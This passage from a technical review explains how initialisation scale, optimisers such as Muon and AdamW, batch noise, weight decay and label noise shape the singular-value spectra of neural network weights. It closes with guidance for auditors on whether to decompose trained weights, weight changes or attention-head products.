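Condensation also occurs in image networks. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the 32 filters started from tiny weights and tended towards two opposite directions by the time the network fitted every training image. Its test accuracy was 97.62 percent. In a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet, condensation was clear in the last convolutional layer but not in the first. The overview describes condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (Chen and Luo, 2024) extends the early-stage analysis to three layers and connects it with the tendency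 of deep matrix factorisation towards low-rank solutions.

Condensed neurons in a trained model don't show that it started from small weights. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can produce condensation even when the initial weights are large. So can weight decay, according to *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026).

### Leaving the first plateau

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves a weaker result for ReLU networks than the rank-one escape of deep linear networks. In the direction in which the weights can leave zero fastest, the second singular value of layer ℓ, counted from the input, is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). Layers near the output are therefore closer to rank one, and the first few may not be low rank.

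This guarantee is of little use for networks of ordinary depth. For layer ℓ, the theorem bounds the share of the total squared singular values that doesn't come from the largest one by 8q/(1 − q), where q = c/√ℓ and c is a constant that depends on the data and the escape speed. Since a share can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when q is below 1/9, or ℓ above 81c². Even with c = 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 81 layers.

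The paper's experiment is better evidence. A six-layer ReLU network with small starting weights, trained on MNIST, developed one dominant singular value in every layer after the first plateau, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network, which suggests that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights to show clear stages.

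The paper uses the four-neuron layer described above to prove that the fastest escape from zero isn't always rank one. The data are eight evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating targets. Rank-one weights can leave zero at a speed of at most √2 − 1, about 0.41, but the four-neuron layer, which has rank two, reaches 0.5. In simulations of this early stage, wider networks took the faster route more often. A rank-two first layer can therefore be the expected result of small initialisation.

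Smooth activations such as tanh are nearly linear close to zero, so the linear theory holds there approximately. Rawal and DeWeese studied fully connected networks with one output, squared error and an activation that passes through zero with a positive slope. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the other layers start with weights of ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the plateau doesn't grow if r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. The same law holds for linear networks, with the full depth in place of r. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with targets made from the class labels, the escape times closely matched the law after Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant.

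They also proved that the output of such a network first grows along a single input direction, the average of yx over the data, however many separate features the target contains. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated Gaussian variables of equal variance and the target is tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂). The first direction is then (1, 1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away from each feature, so finding it by SVD would not identify either one. The theory requires the average to be nonzero, which excludes targets such as |x₁| on symmetric inputs. It also covers training only up to the first escape.

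In this setting, layers that start at ordinary size hardly move before the escape, so their singular values stay close to those of the random start. But the gradient is close to rank one in every layer, so simple learning may be visible in a layer's weight change even when it isn't visible in the weights themselves.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied later plateaus in networks whose output scales as a power of the weights. They considered saddles where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They proved that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time, while those neurons' weights stay small but settle into a direction. For ReLU-type activations, their argument uses a Taylor approximation that needs more smoothness than ReLU has at zero. In experiments, neurons that were inactive at one saddle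 stayed inactive until the next, except those picked out by the settled directions. Their training algorithm, neuron pursuit, imitates this process. It starts with one neuron per layer, then alternates between training the network and adding neurons with carefully chosen weights.

Kumar and Haupt also report that, early in training, several neurons per layer usually became active with ReLU, and the weight matrices had rank one. When ReLU was squared or raised to a higher power, usually only one neuron per layer became active.

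### Low-rank stages and sparse stages

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a reason for this kind of difference. It treats a layer as a sum of units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) and examines how a unit's output depends on its incoming weights.

If the dependence is linear, the strongest direction in the data grows first in every unit, as in deep linear networks, and the matrix becomes low rank. In a two-layer network, let ε be the size of the starting weights and s₁ and s₂ the two largest correlation strengths. When the strongest direction reaches a size of about 1, the others have reached at most about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), which is about 0.03 if ε = 0.001 and s₂ is half of s₁.

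If a weight's growth rate depends quadratically on its size, chance differences between the starting weights determine which units become large. The simplest example is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger reaches 1 at time 499, when the smaller has only reached about 0.002. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 500. One unit becomes large while the others stay near zero, which makes the weights sparse. This happens in networks with quadratic activations and in linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function.

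Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by making all the correlation strengths equal. The intermediate plateaus disappeared in linear networks but only became shorter in linear attention. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on its plateaus. Adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting values were then closer together. Their analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks, but simulations of deeper networks also showed both kinds of stage.

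The table compares the first layer on the plateau where a network behaves as if it had a single unit.

| Network | Incoming weights | Rank | Leading output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All neurons along one line | About 1 | Spread over many neurons |
| ReLU | Active neurons along one ray | About 1 | Spread over the active neurons, with one sign |
| Quadratic | One large neuron, the rest near zero | About 1 | Concentrated on one neuron |

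The entries of the leading output direction u distinguish these networks, which rank alone cannot do. The number 1/Σuᵢ⁴ is 1 when a single neuron carries the direction and n when n neurons carry it equally. In the sparse network, inspecting individual neurons would find the same solution as SVD, but SVD has an advantage when the direction is spread over many neurons.

Rank can also make a simple network look complicated. If ten neurons out of a thousand are active and their incoming weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the stable rank is about ten. With attention, computing the stable rank of each head separately may miss the sparsity, because stable rank ignores overall size. A head that still has tiny random weights has the same stable rank as a head with large random weights. Comparing the norms of the heads would show which ones are active.

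A rank-one stage also needn't lead to the next stage as it does in linear networks. Two-layer tanh networks develop rank-one weights near zero, where tanh is almost linear. Once the weights grow, the curvature of tanh matters, and Zhang and colleagues found that training does not generally guide such networks towards a saddle with one effective unit.

### Low-rank change with smooth activations

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) followed training beyond the first escape. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a fully connected network with activation functions. Their theorem concerns the first layer of a two-layer MLP with d whitened inputs and K outputs, where K is less than d/2. The second layer stays fixed, the loss is squared error, and the first layer starts with all its singular values equal to a small number ε.

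The gradient shows why smoothness matters. Apart from a constant, it is

[σ′(W₁X) ∘ (W₂ᵀE)] Xᵀ,

where X contains the inputs, E the errors, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. When the weights are tiny and σ is smooth, σ′ is nearly the same everywhere, so the gradient is close to a multiple of W₂ᵀEXᵀ, which has rank at most K. The derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1 however small the weights are. It multiplies the errors by a pattern of zeros and ones, which generally raises the rank, so even one training step can make a sizeable change in many directions.

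For smooth activations, the theorem constructs a subspace of 2K input directions from the starting weights and the first gradient alone. Half of these directions come from the gradient's input side, and half come from its output side, carried back through the starting weights. The theorem bounds how much each step can change the weights outside the corresponding block, and the bound loosens as the gradient's leading directions turn away from their starting directions. Small changes outside the block could add up over many steps, so the bound doesn't prove that the total change is low rank. In simulations under the theorem's assumptions, however, the block contained almost all of the change.

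In one comparison with d = 32 and K = 4, the middle 24 singular values of the first layer stayed closer to their starting values with ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, than with ReLU. The associated directions also turned more slowly. The ELU layer therefore kept full rank while most of its learning took place in eight directions. Counting nonzero singular values would not reveal this, but decomposing the weight change would.

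The pattern also appeared in four-layer networks, with unwhitened data, a classification loss and several optimisers, though it was weaker with Adam and Muon. To test whether the remaining directions were needed, Xu, Yaras and colleagues built networks that could use only 2K dimensions in their hidden layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with ten classes, reducing 784 dimensions to 20 barely changed test accuracy when training began in the predicted subspaces. Networks that began in random subspaces of the same size did noticeably worse. This is stronger evidence than the size of the change, because the network could learn the task without the other directions.

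The result was weaker when the researchers trained only the classifier layers of VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10. The restricted version was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, though doubling the number of dimensions closed much of the gap. All these tasks have few outputs. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the number of outputs, K, is usually larger than the width of its layers, and the theorem's assumption fails.

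### Transformers and ordinary starting weights

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to extend the linear theory to attention. It proves that the weights gain rank in stages when the attention matrices are diagonal and start very small. The singular directions of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, so the network doesn't have to learn them. The theorem therefore explains when rank grows, but not which directions a full matrix would learn or whether neighbouring layers would align.

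Their experiments used ordinary transformers without these restrictions. The difference between the trained and initial weights was low rank, but the trained weights were not. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 random matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1/√1000 has a largest singular value of about 2 and a stable rank of about 250. Adding a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 1 barely changes either number.

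Later experiments tested transformers with smaller starting weights. Xu and colleagues' overview describes a task with four simple arithmetic functions, which combine into 16 ordered pairs. The transformer trained on 14 pairs and was tested on the other two. Its weights started with standard deviation m^(−g), where m is the layer width, so a larger g means smaller weights. With the largest starting weights, the model memorised its training examples. With smaller ones, it could handle new numbers in familiar pairs, and with still smaller ones it solved the unseen pairs too. As g rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.8, the neurons of the first layer's query matrix also became more condensed. These results link small starting weights, condensation and better generalisation on one artificial task, but don't show that condensation caused the improvement.

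The usual starting scales don't count as small in the theory. The overview restates a theorem by Luo and colleagues (2021) for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of large m. If both layers start with standard deviation m^(−g), the first-layer weights change little relative to their starting size when g is below ½, and by much more than their starting size when g is above ½. Jacot and colleagues found the same boundary for linear networks.

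The overview assigns g = ½ to the Xavier and Kaiming schemes, which are standard in current software. For the network in the theorem, Xavier falls on the boundary and Kaiming on the lazy side. Kaiming scales the first layer by the number of inputs, which stays fixed as the hidden layer widens, so the product of the two layers' standard deviations shrinks only as m^(−½). The theorem requires it to shrink faster than 1/m.

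If models of every size use the same standard deviation, the layer's width determines which side of the m^(−½) boundary it falls on. A value of 0.02 equals m^(−½) at width 2,500, so it is on the small side for a layer of width 1,000 and on the large side for one of width 10,000. This is only a rough guide for transformers, because the theorem doesn't cover attention, skip connections or normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers would gain units at each stage, and suggest that skip connections might allow a transformer to bring whole layers into use one after another.

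For a transformer with ordinary starting weights, the change in weights during training is therefore more likely to be low-rank than the weights themselves. No known conservation law guarantees alignment between the transformer's layers, so it has to be measured.

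## How the optimiser, batch noise and weight decay shape the singular values

The theory so far mostly describes plain gradient descent, with tiny steps, exact gradients and no penalty on the weights. But developers train large models with optimisers that rescale the gradient, a small random batch of data at each step, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Any of these choices can create or remove low-rank structure in the weights even when the task stays the same, so interpreting a model's singular values requires knowing how it was trained.

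### Muon and equal growth

AdamW, for years the default optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of a weight matrix separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It adds up recent gradients into a matrix G with the SVD USVᵀ, and then makes the update

W ← W − ηUVᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. Strong and weak directions of the gradient therefore receive steps of the same size. An SVD at every step would cost too much, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes singular values towards 1. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simpler version with an exact SVD and no memory of earlier gradients.

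*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) compares this simplified Muon with gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. Under gradient descent, a small singular value grows in proportion to its current size. Under Muon with exact gradients, once the layers have aligned, every singular value grows by η at each step until its mode reaches the target.

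Suppose we use Muon with η = 0.01 on the earlier example with target strengths 2 and 1, and all singular values start near zero. Both singular values of each layer reach 1 after about 100 steps, when the weaker mode is fully learned. The stronger mode keeps growing until its singular value reaches √2, about 1.41, after 141 steps. Each layer's stable rank is 2 for the first 100 steps and then falls to 1.5. Gradient descent reached the same final stable rank, but only after a nearly rank-one stage that doesn't occur with Muon.

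This difference doesn't show up in the loss. At step 100 under Muon, the loss is 0.5, about the same as on the gradient-descent plateau, even though the network has learned all of the weaker mode and half of the stronger one.

Rhee and colleagues found that, with the change of optimiser, the two layers still become more aligned early in training, and smaller starting weights lead to more nearly balanced solutions. In a simple model, the misalignment between layers (one minus the squared cosine) shrinks as (t/α)⁻⁴, where t is training time multiplied by the learning rate and α is the larger of the starting scale and the step size. In another simple model, the misalignment with the target's leading direction shrinks as (t/α)^(−2(1−1/s)), where s is the ratio of the two largest target strengths. When t/α is 100 and s is 2, the two misalignments are of order 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² respectively. If the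 two strengths are nearly equal, alignment with the target stalls.

These rates matched simulations of larger factorisation problems, but the analysis leaves out momentum, weight decay and the Newton–Schulz approximation. It still suggests that a Muon-trained model may show only one part of the signature, with well-aligned layers but no dominant singular value.

### When equal growth changes the solution

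In the two-mode example, both optimisers end with the same weights, but they can end with different weights when many solutions fit the training data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows this with a routing task that has seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the network must map each number to a fixed output vector. All signals pass through one shared 64-by-64 linear layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output sources.

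Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a batch, also solved the unseen pairs. Their shared layer had a rank of about four, the number of dimensions the task needs. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs just as well but did poorly on the unseen ones, and its shared layer spread over many more directions. This network had memorised the pairs separately instead of finding a simple solution, so an SVD showing high rank would have described it correctly.

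A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it could also continue sequences in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, and it relied on one attention head more than the other. When trained with Muon, it used both heads more evenly and did poorly on steps of −2.

A network can learn a simple solution that relies on a shortcut instead of the intended feature, so a dominant singular direction may correspond to a shortcut. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each handwritten digit at a position that gave away the label. SGD favoured whichever feature was stronger, so on digits without the pixel it gave better accuracy than Muon if the added pixel had been faint, and worse accuracy if it had been bright.

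### Small batches and incomplete flattening

Muon in practice differs from spectral gradient descent with exact gradients, and two of the differences partly restore the preference for strong directions.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies how batch noise affects Muon. Without noise, Muon's step for a mode depends only on the sign of the gap between the mode's strength and its target, so gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 both produce a step of 1. Noise sometimes flips this sign, more often when the gap is small, so the average step over many batches again depends on the size of the gradient. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average step is 0.08 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.16 for a gap of 0.2.

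For aligned, balanced networks of N layers, with strong noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, the strength s of a mode with target T follows

ds/dt = s^(1−1/N) (T − s),

after a change of time scale. Gradient descent has the power 2 − 2/N instead. In a two-layer network, the new law makes each layer's small singular values grow at a rate proportional to T, regardless of their current size. In the two-mode example, the stronger singular value therefore leads by a factor of at most about two, however small the starting weights. When the stronger mode is halfway to its target, the weaker one has reached 0.31 and each layer has a stable rank of 1.31. This lies between 1.001 for gradient descent and 2 for Muon without noise. Deeper networks separate the modes more, and Jacobs and Burkholz also saw clearer separation in experiments with real batches than in their formula.

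The effect varied greatly between the larger models trained with Muon. In DeiT-small, a vision transformer, the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices rose by about 42 percent from the smallest to the largest batches. In a 162-million-parameter language model, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 percent. These totals, of about 43,000, are too large to be entropies, so they count directions. On this evidence, batch noise has a real but weak effect in language models.

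The other difference is that Newton–Schulz iteration stops after a few rounds, so weak directions in the gradient remain weak. Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, analysed the cubic version, which replaces each singular value x of the normalised gradient by 1.5x − 0.5x³. A very small singular value grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round, so 0.01 becomes 0.05 after four rounds and 0.53 after ten.

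Long's analysis covers networks that compute the squared length of Wx and have target strengths 3, 2 and 1. One row of W starts at a small scale ε and the others at the smaller scale ε^1.25. As ε approaches zero, the second direction joins the first near the origin only if 1.5^K × 2/3 exceeds 1.25, where K is the number of rounds of the optimiser's polynomial. This product is 1 for one round and 1.5 for two. The weights leave the origin with rank one for one round, rank two for two or three rounds, and rank three for four or more. Simulated runs with up to three rounds approached the rank-one saddle that gradient descent visits, while runs with four to six rounds avoided it. These counts depend on the polynomial, the target strengths and the unusual starting weights, so they don't transfer to language models.

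The incomplete flattening may matter more as models grow. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the accumulated gradients in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After a short initial period, the gradients' normalised singular values settled at lower levels in larger models. A fixed number of rounds should therefore leave a larger model's updates less flat.

### Muon in large models

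According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, the developers of three large Chinese language models, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, used Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-4.5. Dragutinović and colleagues name the small open model NanoChat and mention only speculation about other industrial models. An auditor who has only the weights may therefore not know which optimiser produced them.

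Different matrices in the same model may be trained with different optimisers. The Muon runs in *NuMuon* (2026), for example, used AdamW for the embedding and output matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Comparing the singular values of these matrices with those of the hidden layers would partly compare the optimisers.

Measured spectra mostly agree with the theory. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) explains that AdamW has to build up a matrix through many low-rank steps, whereas a single Muon step can have full rank. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the query, key and value matrices in NanoChat had higher stable rank and higher singular-value entropy throughout training with Muon than with Adam.

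The size of the difference depends on the data. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW collapsed the stable rank of small language models trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 images, AdamW caused no such collapse and performed better than Muon. A low stable rank in an AdamW-trained language model may therefore reflect an interaction between the optimiser and the text, and doesn't by itself show that the model found a simple solution.

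*NuMuon* gives the clearest evidence that the rank of a language model's weights depends partly on the optimiser. It modifies Muon to favour low-rank updates. In models with 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters, this consistently produced weights of lower rank than Muon did. The training loss stayed close to Muon's, with a small deviation late in training.

### How weight decay removes directions

Weight decay usually adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss for each weight matrix, where ‖W‖² is the sum of its squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a network with only one matrix, trained on whitened data, this shrinks every singular value by the same proportion. A mode with target strength T ends at T/(1 + λ), so the rank doesn't change.

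The result is different if two matrices multiply each other. Suppose they carry a mode with singular values a and b, so that its strength is s = ab. The penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). For a given s this is smallest when a = b, where it equals λs. Summed over all modes, the smallest possible penalty is λ times the sum of the product's singular values. This sum is the nuclear norm, the same quantity that Arora and colleagues minimised in their comparison with matrix completion. Minimising ½(T − s)² + λs gives

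s = T − λ if T is greater than λ, and s = 0 otherwise.

For target strengths of 2 and 1, a decay of 0.2 leaves strengths of 1.8 and 0.8, while a decay of 1.2 leaves 0.8 and 0. The larger decay therefore makes the network exactly rank one, but the network loses the weaker part of the task. Neither result depends on small starting weights.

Transformers contain such products, since attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. The threshold may be too low to matter, because *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found nearly full-rank attention products at the default decay. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty to each matrix directly, which subtracts from its singular values instead of scaling them. Language models with 124 to 500 million parameters trained this way compressed better to low rank than models trained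 with ordinary decay to the same validation loss.

With three or more layers, small starting weights and decay can together remove modes that either alone would allow. In an aligned, balanced network, each layer's singular value follows

da/dt = a^(N−1)(T − aᴺ) − λa.

For three layers, a small singular value grows only if it exceeds about λ/T. Suppose both modes in the example start with a = 0.01 in each layer, and λ is 0.015. The thresholds are then 0.0075 for the stronger mode and 0.015 for the weaker one, so the stronger mode grows, the weaker one dies out, and the final rank is one. A network with larger starting weights would learn both modes, so the rank of one would result from the training settings rather than the task.

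Weight decay also aligns layers that started out of balance. For neighbouring layers A and B of a linear network under gradient flow, adding decay to the earlier derivation gives

d(BᵀB − AAᵀ)/dt = −2λ(BᵀB − AAᵀ).

With weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance between layers shrinks exponentially. If λ is 0.01, it falls to a thousandth of its starting size by time 345. With ReLU, this holds only for the diagonal entries of the imbalance, so weight decay need not align the layers' singular directions.

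Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, proved a related result for discrete gradient descent. They considered classifiers with one output and logistic loss, trained with weight decay until the weights stop changing. If the network is linear, every layer then has rank at most one, whatever its starting weights. For a broader class of networks, they proved that the average ratio of ‖W‖ to the largest singular value cannot exceed a limit that falls as decay increases. They call this ratio the stable rank, but it is the square root of the stable rank used here. In their experiments, the ratio fell with stronger decay even in networks that misclassified many examples, so low rank is not evidence that a network has solved its task.

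### How decay erases the starting weights

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why weight decay can lower rank, which applies even when no weight matrices are multiplied together. The gradient from one example has rank at most one in a fully connected layer, or at most m in a convolutional layer that applies its filters to m patches of an image. The gradient from a batch of B examples therefore has rank at most B in the fully connected layer and mB in the convolutional one.

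Their version of decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. After n steps, the weights are the old weights times (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ, plus n recent updates with a total rank of at most mBn. The old weights, whatever their rank, fade away exponentially. The main theorem states that after enough training, W divided by its norm lies within a distance ε of a matrix with rank at most

mB ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

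The theorem assumes a differentiable loss, ηλ below 0.5, and a weight norm whose relative change from one step to the next tends to zero. It doesn't restrict the data or the starting weights, and the limit doesn't grow with the width of the layer.

However, the limit is usually too high to be informative. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, it is about 6.8 million for a fully connected layer. Galanti and colleagues also tested the limit on a network with layers 10,000 neurons wide, using batches of six and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11,000, still more than the width.

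The theorem's qualitative predictions were more accurate. In ResNet-18 image classifiers, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, which Galanti and colleagues measured by counting singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The effect on test accuracy was marginal. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a much lower rank limit of two for the first layer of a two-layer network trained with SGD and weight decay, but only if the gradient is zero on every possible batch. If the batch gradients are only small, the layer's weights are close to a matrix of rank at most two.

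The same calculation shows how much of its random initialisation a model retains. AdamW's weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. After 100,000 steps with an average learning rate η of 0.00015 and a decay λ of 0.1, about 22 percent of the starting matrix W₀ remains. Subtracting all of W₀ from the trained weights would leave −0.78W₀, a full-rank random matrix, in the weight change. Subtracting 0.22W₀ instead isolates the accumulated updates. An auditor can calculate this fraction from the learning-rate schedule alone.

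### Noisy labels and large steps

Gradient flow conserves the balance between layers, but real training steps have a finite size. For a linear neuron with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a, one step on an example x with prediction error r changes ‖w‖² − a² by

η²r²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²).

This is tiny for a small learning rate. If the labels contain random noise, though, r never settles at zero, and the changes accumulate.

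Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, used this to explain how noise can move a wide network out of the lazy regime. The first-layer weights start at ordinary size and the outgoing weights start much smaller, so the expression above is usually negative and the first-layer weights shrink until the network enters the rich regime. The neurons then turn towards the true solution. The predicted time to leave the lazy regime is proportional to 1/(σ²η²), where σ is the size of the noise and η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples this time. Label noise can therefore have a similar effect to starting with small weights. They also credit Varre and colleagues with showing that label noise gradually lowers the rank of the weights.

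Noise can also shape the spectrum in ways unrelated to what the network computes. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained linear networks of the form (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x to reproduce their input. The labels were the inputs plus noise with a different variance in each direction. Any pair of layers that invert each other solves the task, including W₁ = W₂ = 0, and all these solutions have the same expected loss.

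SGD consistently favoured solutions in which the singular values of I + W₁ were the fourth roots of the noise variances. Arditi and colleagues attribute this to the finite step size, which adds an approximate penalty on the average squared gradient. For a direction with noise variance ν and singular value s, the penalty is proportional to s² + ν/s², which is smallest when s⁴ = ν. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another therefore has twice its singular value, even though the network as a whole has the same effect on both directions. The argument doesn't prove that SGD must reach these solutions, but networks with 16 inputs matched the prediction closely.

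The usual alignment check would fail on these networks, even though their layers share all their directions. The second layer undoes the first, so its singular values are the inverses of the first layer's. The first layer's strongest output direction therefore matches the second layer's weakest input direction, and the cosine between the two leading directions is zero. In a three-layer version, only the first and last layers reflect the noise, and the middle layer's singular values are all equal.

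Weight decay moved the singular values of I + W₁ towards 1 but, with unequal noise, didn't shrink the weights W₁ and W₂ to zero. When each was instead written as a product of two trainable matrices, both products shrank to zero even without weight decay. The two versions can compute the same functions, so the difference comes entirely from how the network represents its weights.

Large learning rates can also restore balance without noise. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied learning rates so large that the network oscillates around the solution instead of settling. For a mode with target strength T in a network of N layers, this happens when the learning rate η exceeds 2/(N T^(2−2/N)). They proved that, within a range just above this limit, the differences between the layers' singular values shrink to zero.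 Their proof assumes small starting weights and singular directions that have already aligned, so it doesn't explain alignment.

In the two-layer example, the learning-rate limit is 0.5 for the stronger mode and 1 for the weaker one, so at a learning rate of 0.6 only the stronger mode keeps oscillating. A single checkpoint could then give a misleading singular value for that mode, so comparing several is safer.

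### Reading a spectrum by its recipe

The table applies these results to hidden weight matrices. Real training runs combine settings from several rows, and a comparison run with one setting changed is better evidence of that setting's effect than any single row.

| Recipe | Expected spectrum | What a low rank would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, very small start, no decay | Directions appear one at a time, strongest first | Training stopped early, or a low-rank solution fits the data |
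| Gradient descent, ordinary start, no decay | Random starting values remain; learning shows mainly in the weight change | In the weight change, a few directions carried most of the learning; in the weights themselves, it would be unexpected |
| AdamW, ordinary start, modest decay | Often a lower stable rank than with Muon on text | Possibly an effect of the optimiser on that kind of data |
| Muon, very large batches | Directions grow together, and the weakest finish first | The task probably needs few directions; early stopping is an unlikely cause |
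| Muon, small batches | Stronger directions lead, sometimes only slightly | The task has a few strong directions, or batch noise held back the weaker ones |
| Strong weight decay | Products of matrices lose their weak directions | Decay removed whatever fell below its threshold, including useful parts of the task |
| Noisy labels, long training | Singular values partly follow the noise | The noise may have favoured a low-rank solution among several that fit |
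| Very large learning rate | Balanced layers; the strongest values may oscillate | The same as for gradient descent, if several checkpoints agree |

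## Choosing the matrix and telling a real singular value from noise

Before interpreting any singular value, an auditor has to decide which matrix to decompose and what singular values to expect from random weights of the same size. An ordinary layer can look nearly rank one if the auditor chooses the wrong matrix, and a poor noise estimate can lead them to mistake almost a third of a purely random matrix for learned structure.

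### Weights or weight change

The model uses the trained weights, and decomposing them requires only the model file. They are a good choice if training began from very small weights or if weight decay has erased the initial weights, because little of the original randomness remains. If the initial weights were of ordinary size and weight decay was not strong, the change in the weights since initialisation usually shows more clearly what training did.

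In *InRank*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for subtracting the starting weights from the current ones. They study this difference, the cumulative weight update, in a linear network with two weight matrices. If the inputs are orthogonal and the starting weights already line up with the modes of the target, the change in each mode's strength is the exact solution from the earlier two-mode example minus its starting value. Every mode's change therefore starts at zero, however large the starting weights are.

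Suppose two modes have target strengths 2 and 1, and both start at 0.5. When the stronger mode reaches 1, the weaker one has reached 0.63, so it is hard to tell from the product of the layers that one mode is ahead. The modes have grown by 0.5 and 0.13, a ratio of 3.7. Subtracting the starting values therefore makes the order of learning easier to see, although the change is much further from rank one than it would be after a tiny start.

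The proof doesn't cover random starts or activation functions, so Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments. They decomposed the change in each layer's weights separately. In a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, directions emerged one after another from three standard initialisations, and the same pattern appeared in transformers trained with SGD and Adam. Their training method, InRank, freezes the starting weights and learns a low-rank change, adding directions as needed. GPT-2 models trained with InRank predicted text about as well as those trained the ordinary way, while using at most 33 percent of the available rank. For a matrix with 768 singular values, that limit still allows about 250 directions.

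Subtracting the starting matrix W₀ helps only while it is still present in the trained weights W. InRank keeps it there by freezing it, but ordinary weight decay shrinks it, so an auditor should then subtract only the fraction that remains. The auditor can calculate this fraction from the learning-rate schedule, as described earlier, or estimate it as ⟨W, W₀⟩/‖W₀‖², where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. In a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, adding an unrelated matrix with the same norm as W₀ typically changes this estimate by only about 0.001.

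Comparing the singular values before and after training can miss most of what changed, so the difference between the two matrices should be decomposed instead. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) further trained language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on specialised text such as mathematics. The singular values barely moved, and most of the adaptation came from changes in the singular vectors. Putting the old singular values back into the adapted model didn't change its quality. The researchers could also discard up to half of the singular values of the weight change, starting with the smallest, without a significant loss. The change was therefore partly redundant, but this test doesn't show that it had only a few important directions.

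### Removing arbitrary bases and scales

In a transformer, each attention head scores how relevant a token with vector y is to a token with vector x. The score is proportional to

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged. If M multiplies one of the head's internal coordinates by 100, W_Q will usually look nearly rank one, although the head behaves exactly as before. The product W_QᵀW_K doesn't depend on M, so its singular values describe the head itself. The same argument favours the product W_O W_V, where the value matrix W_V extracts information from a token and the output matrix W_O writes it back into the model.

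Gradient flow constrains M because it conserves W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ, by the same derivation as for neighbouring linear layers. If both matrices start tiny, they therefore grow equal singular values, each the square root of a singular value of the product W_QᵀW_K. Adam doesn't conserve this difference, so the product is the safer choice for most language models.

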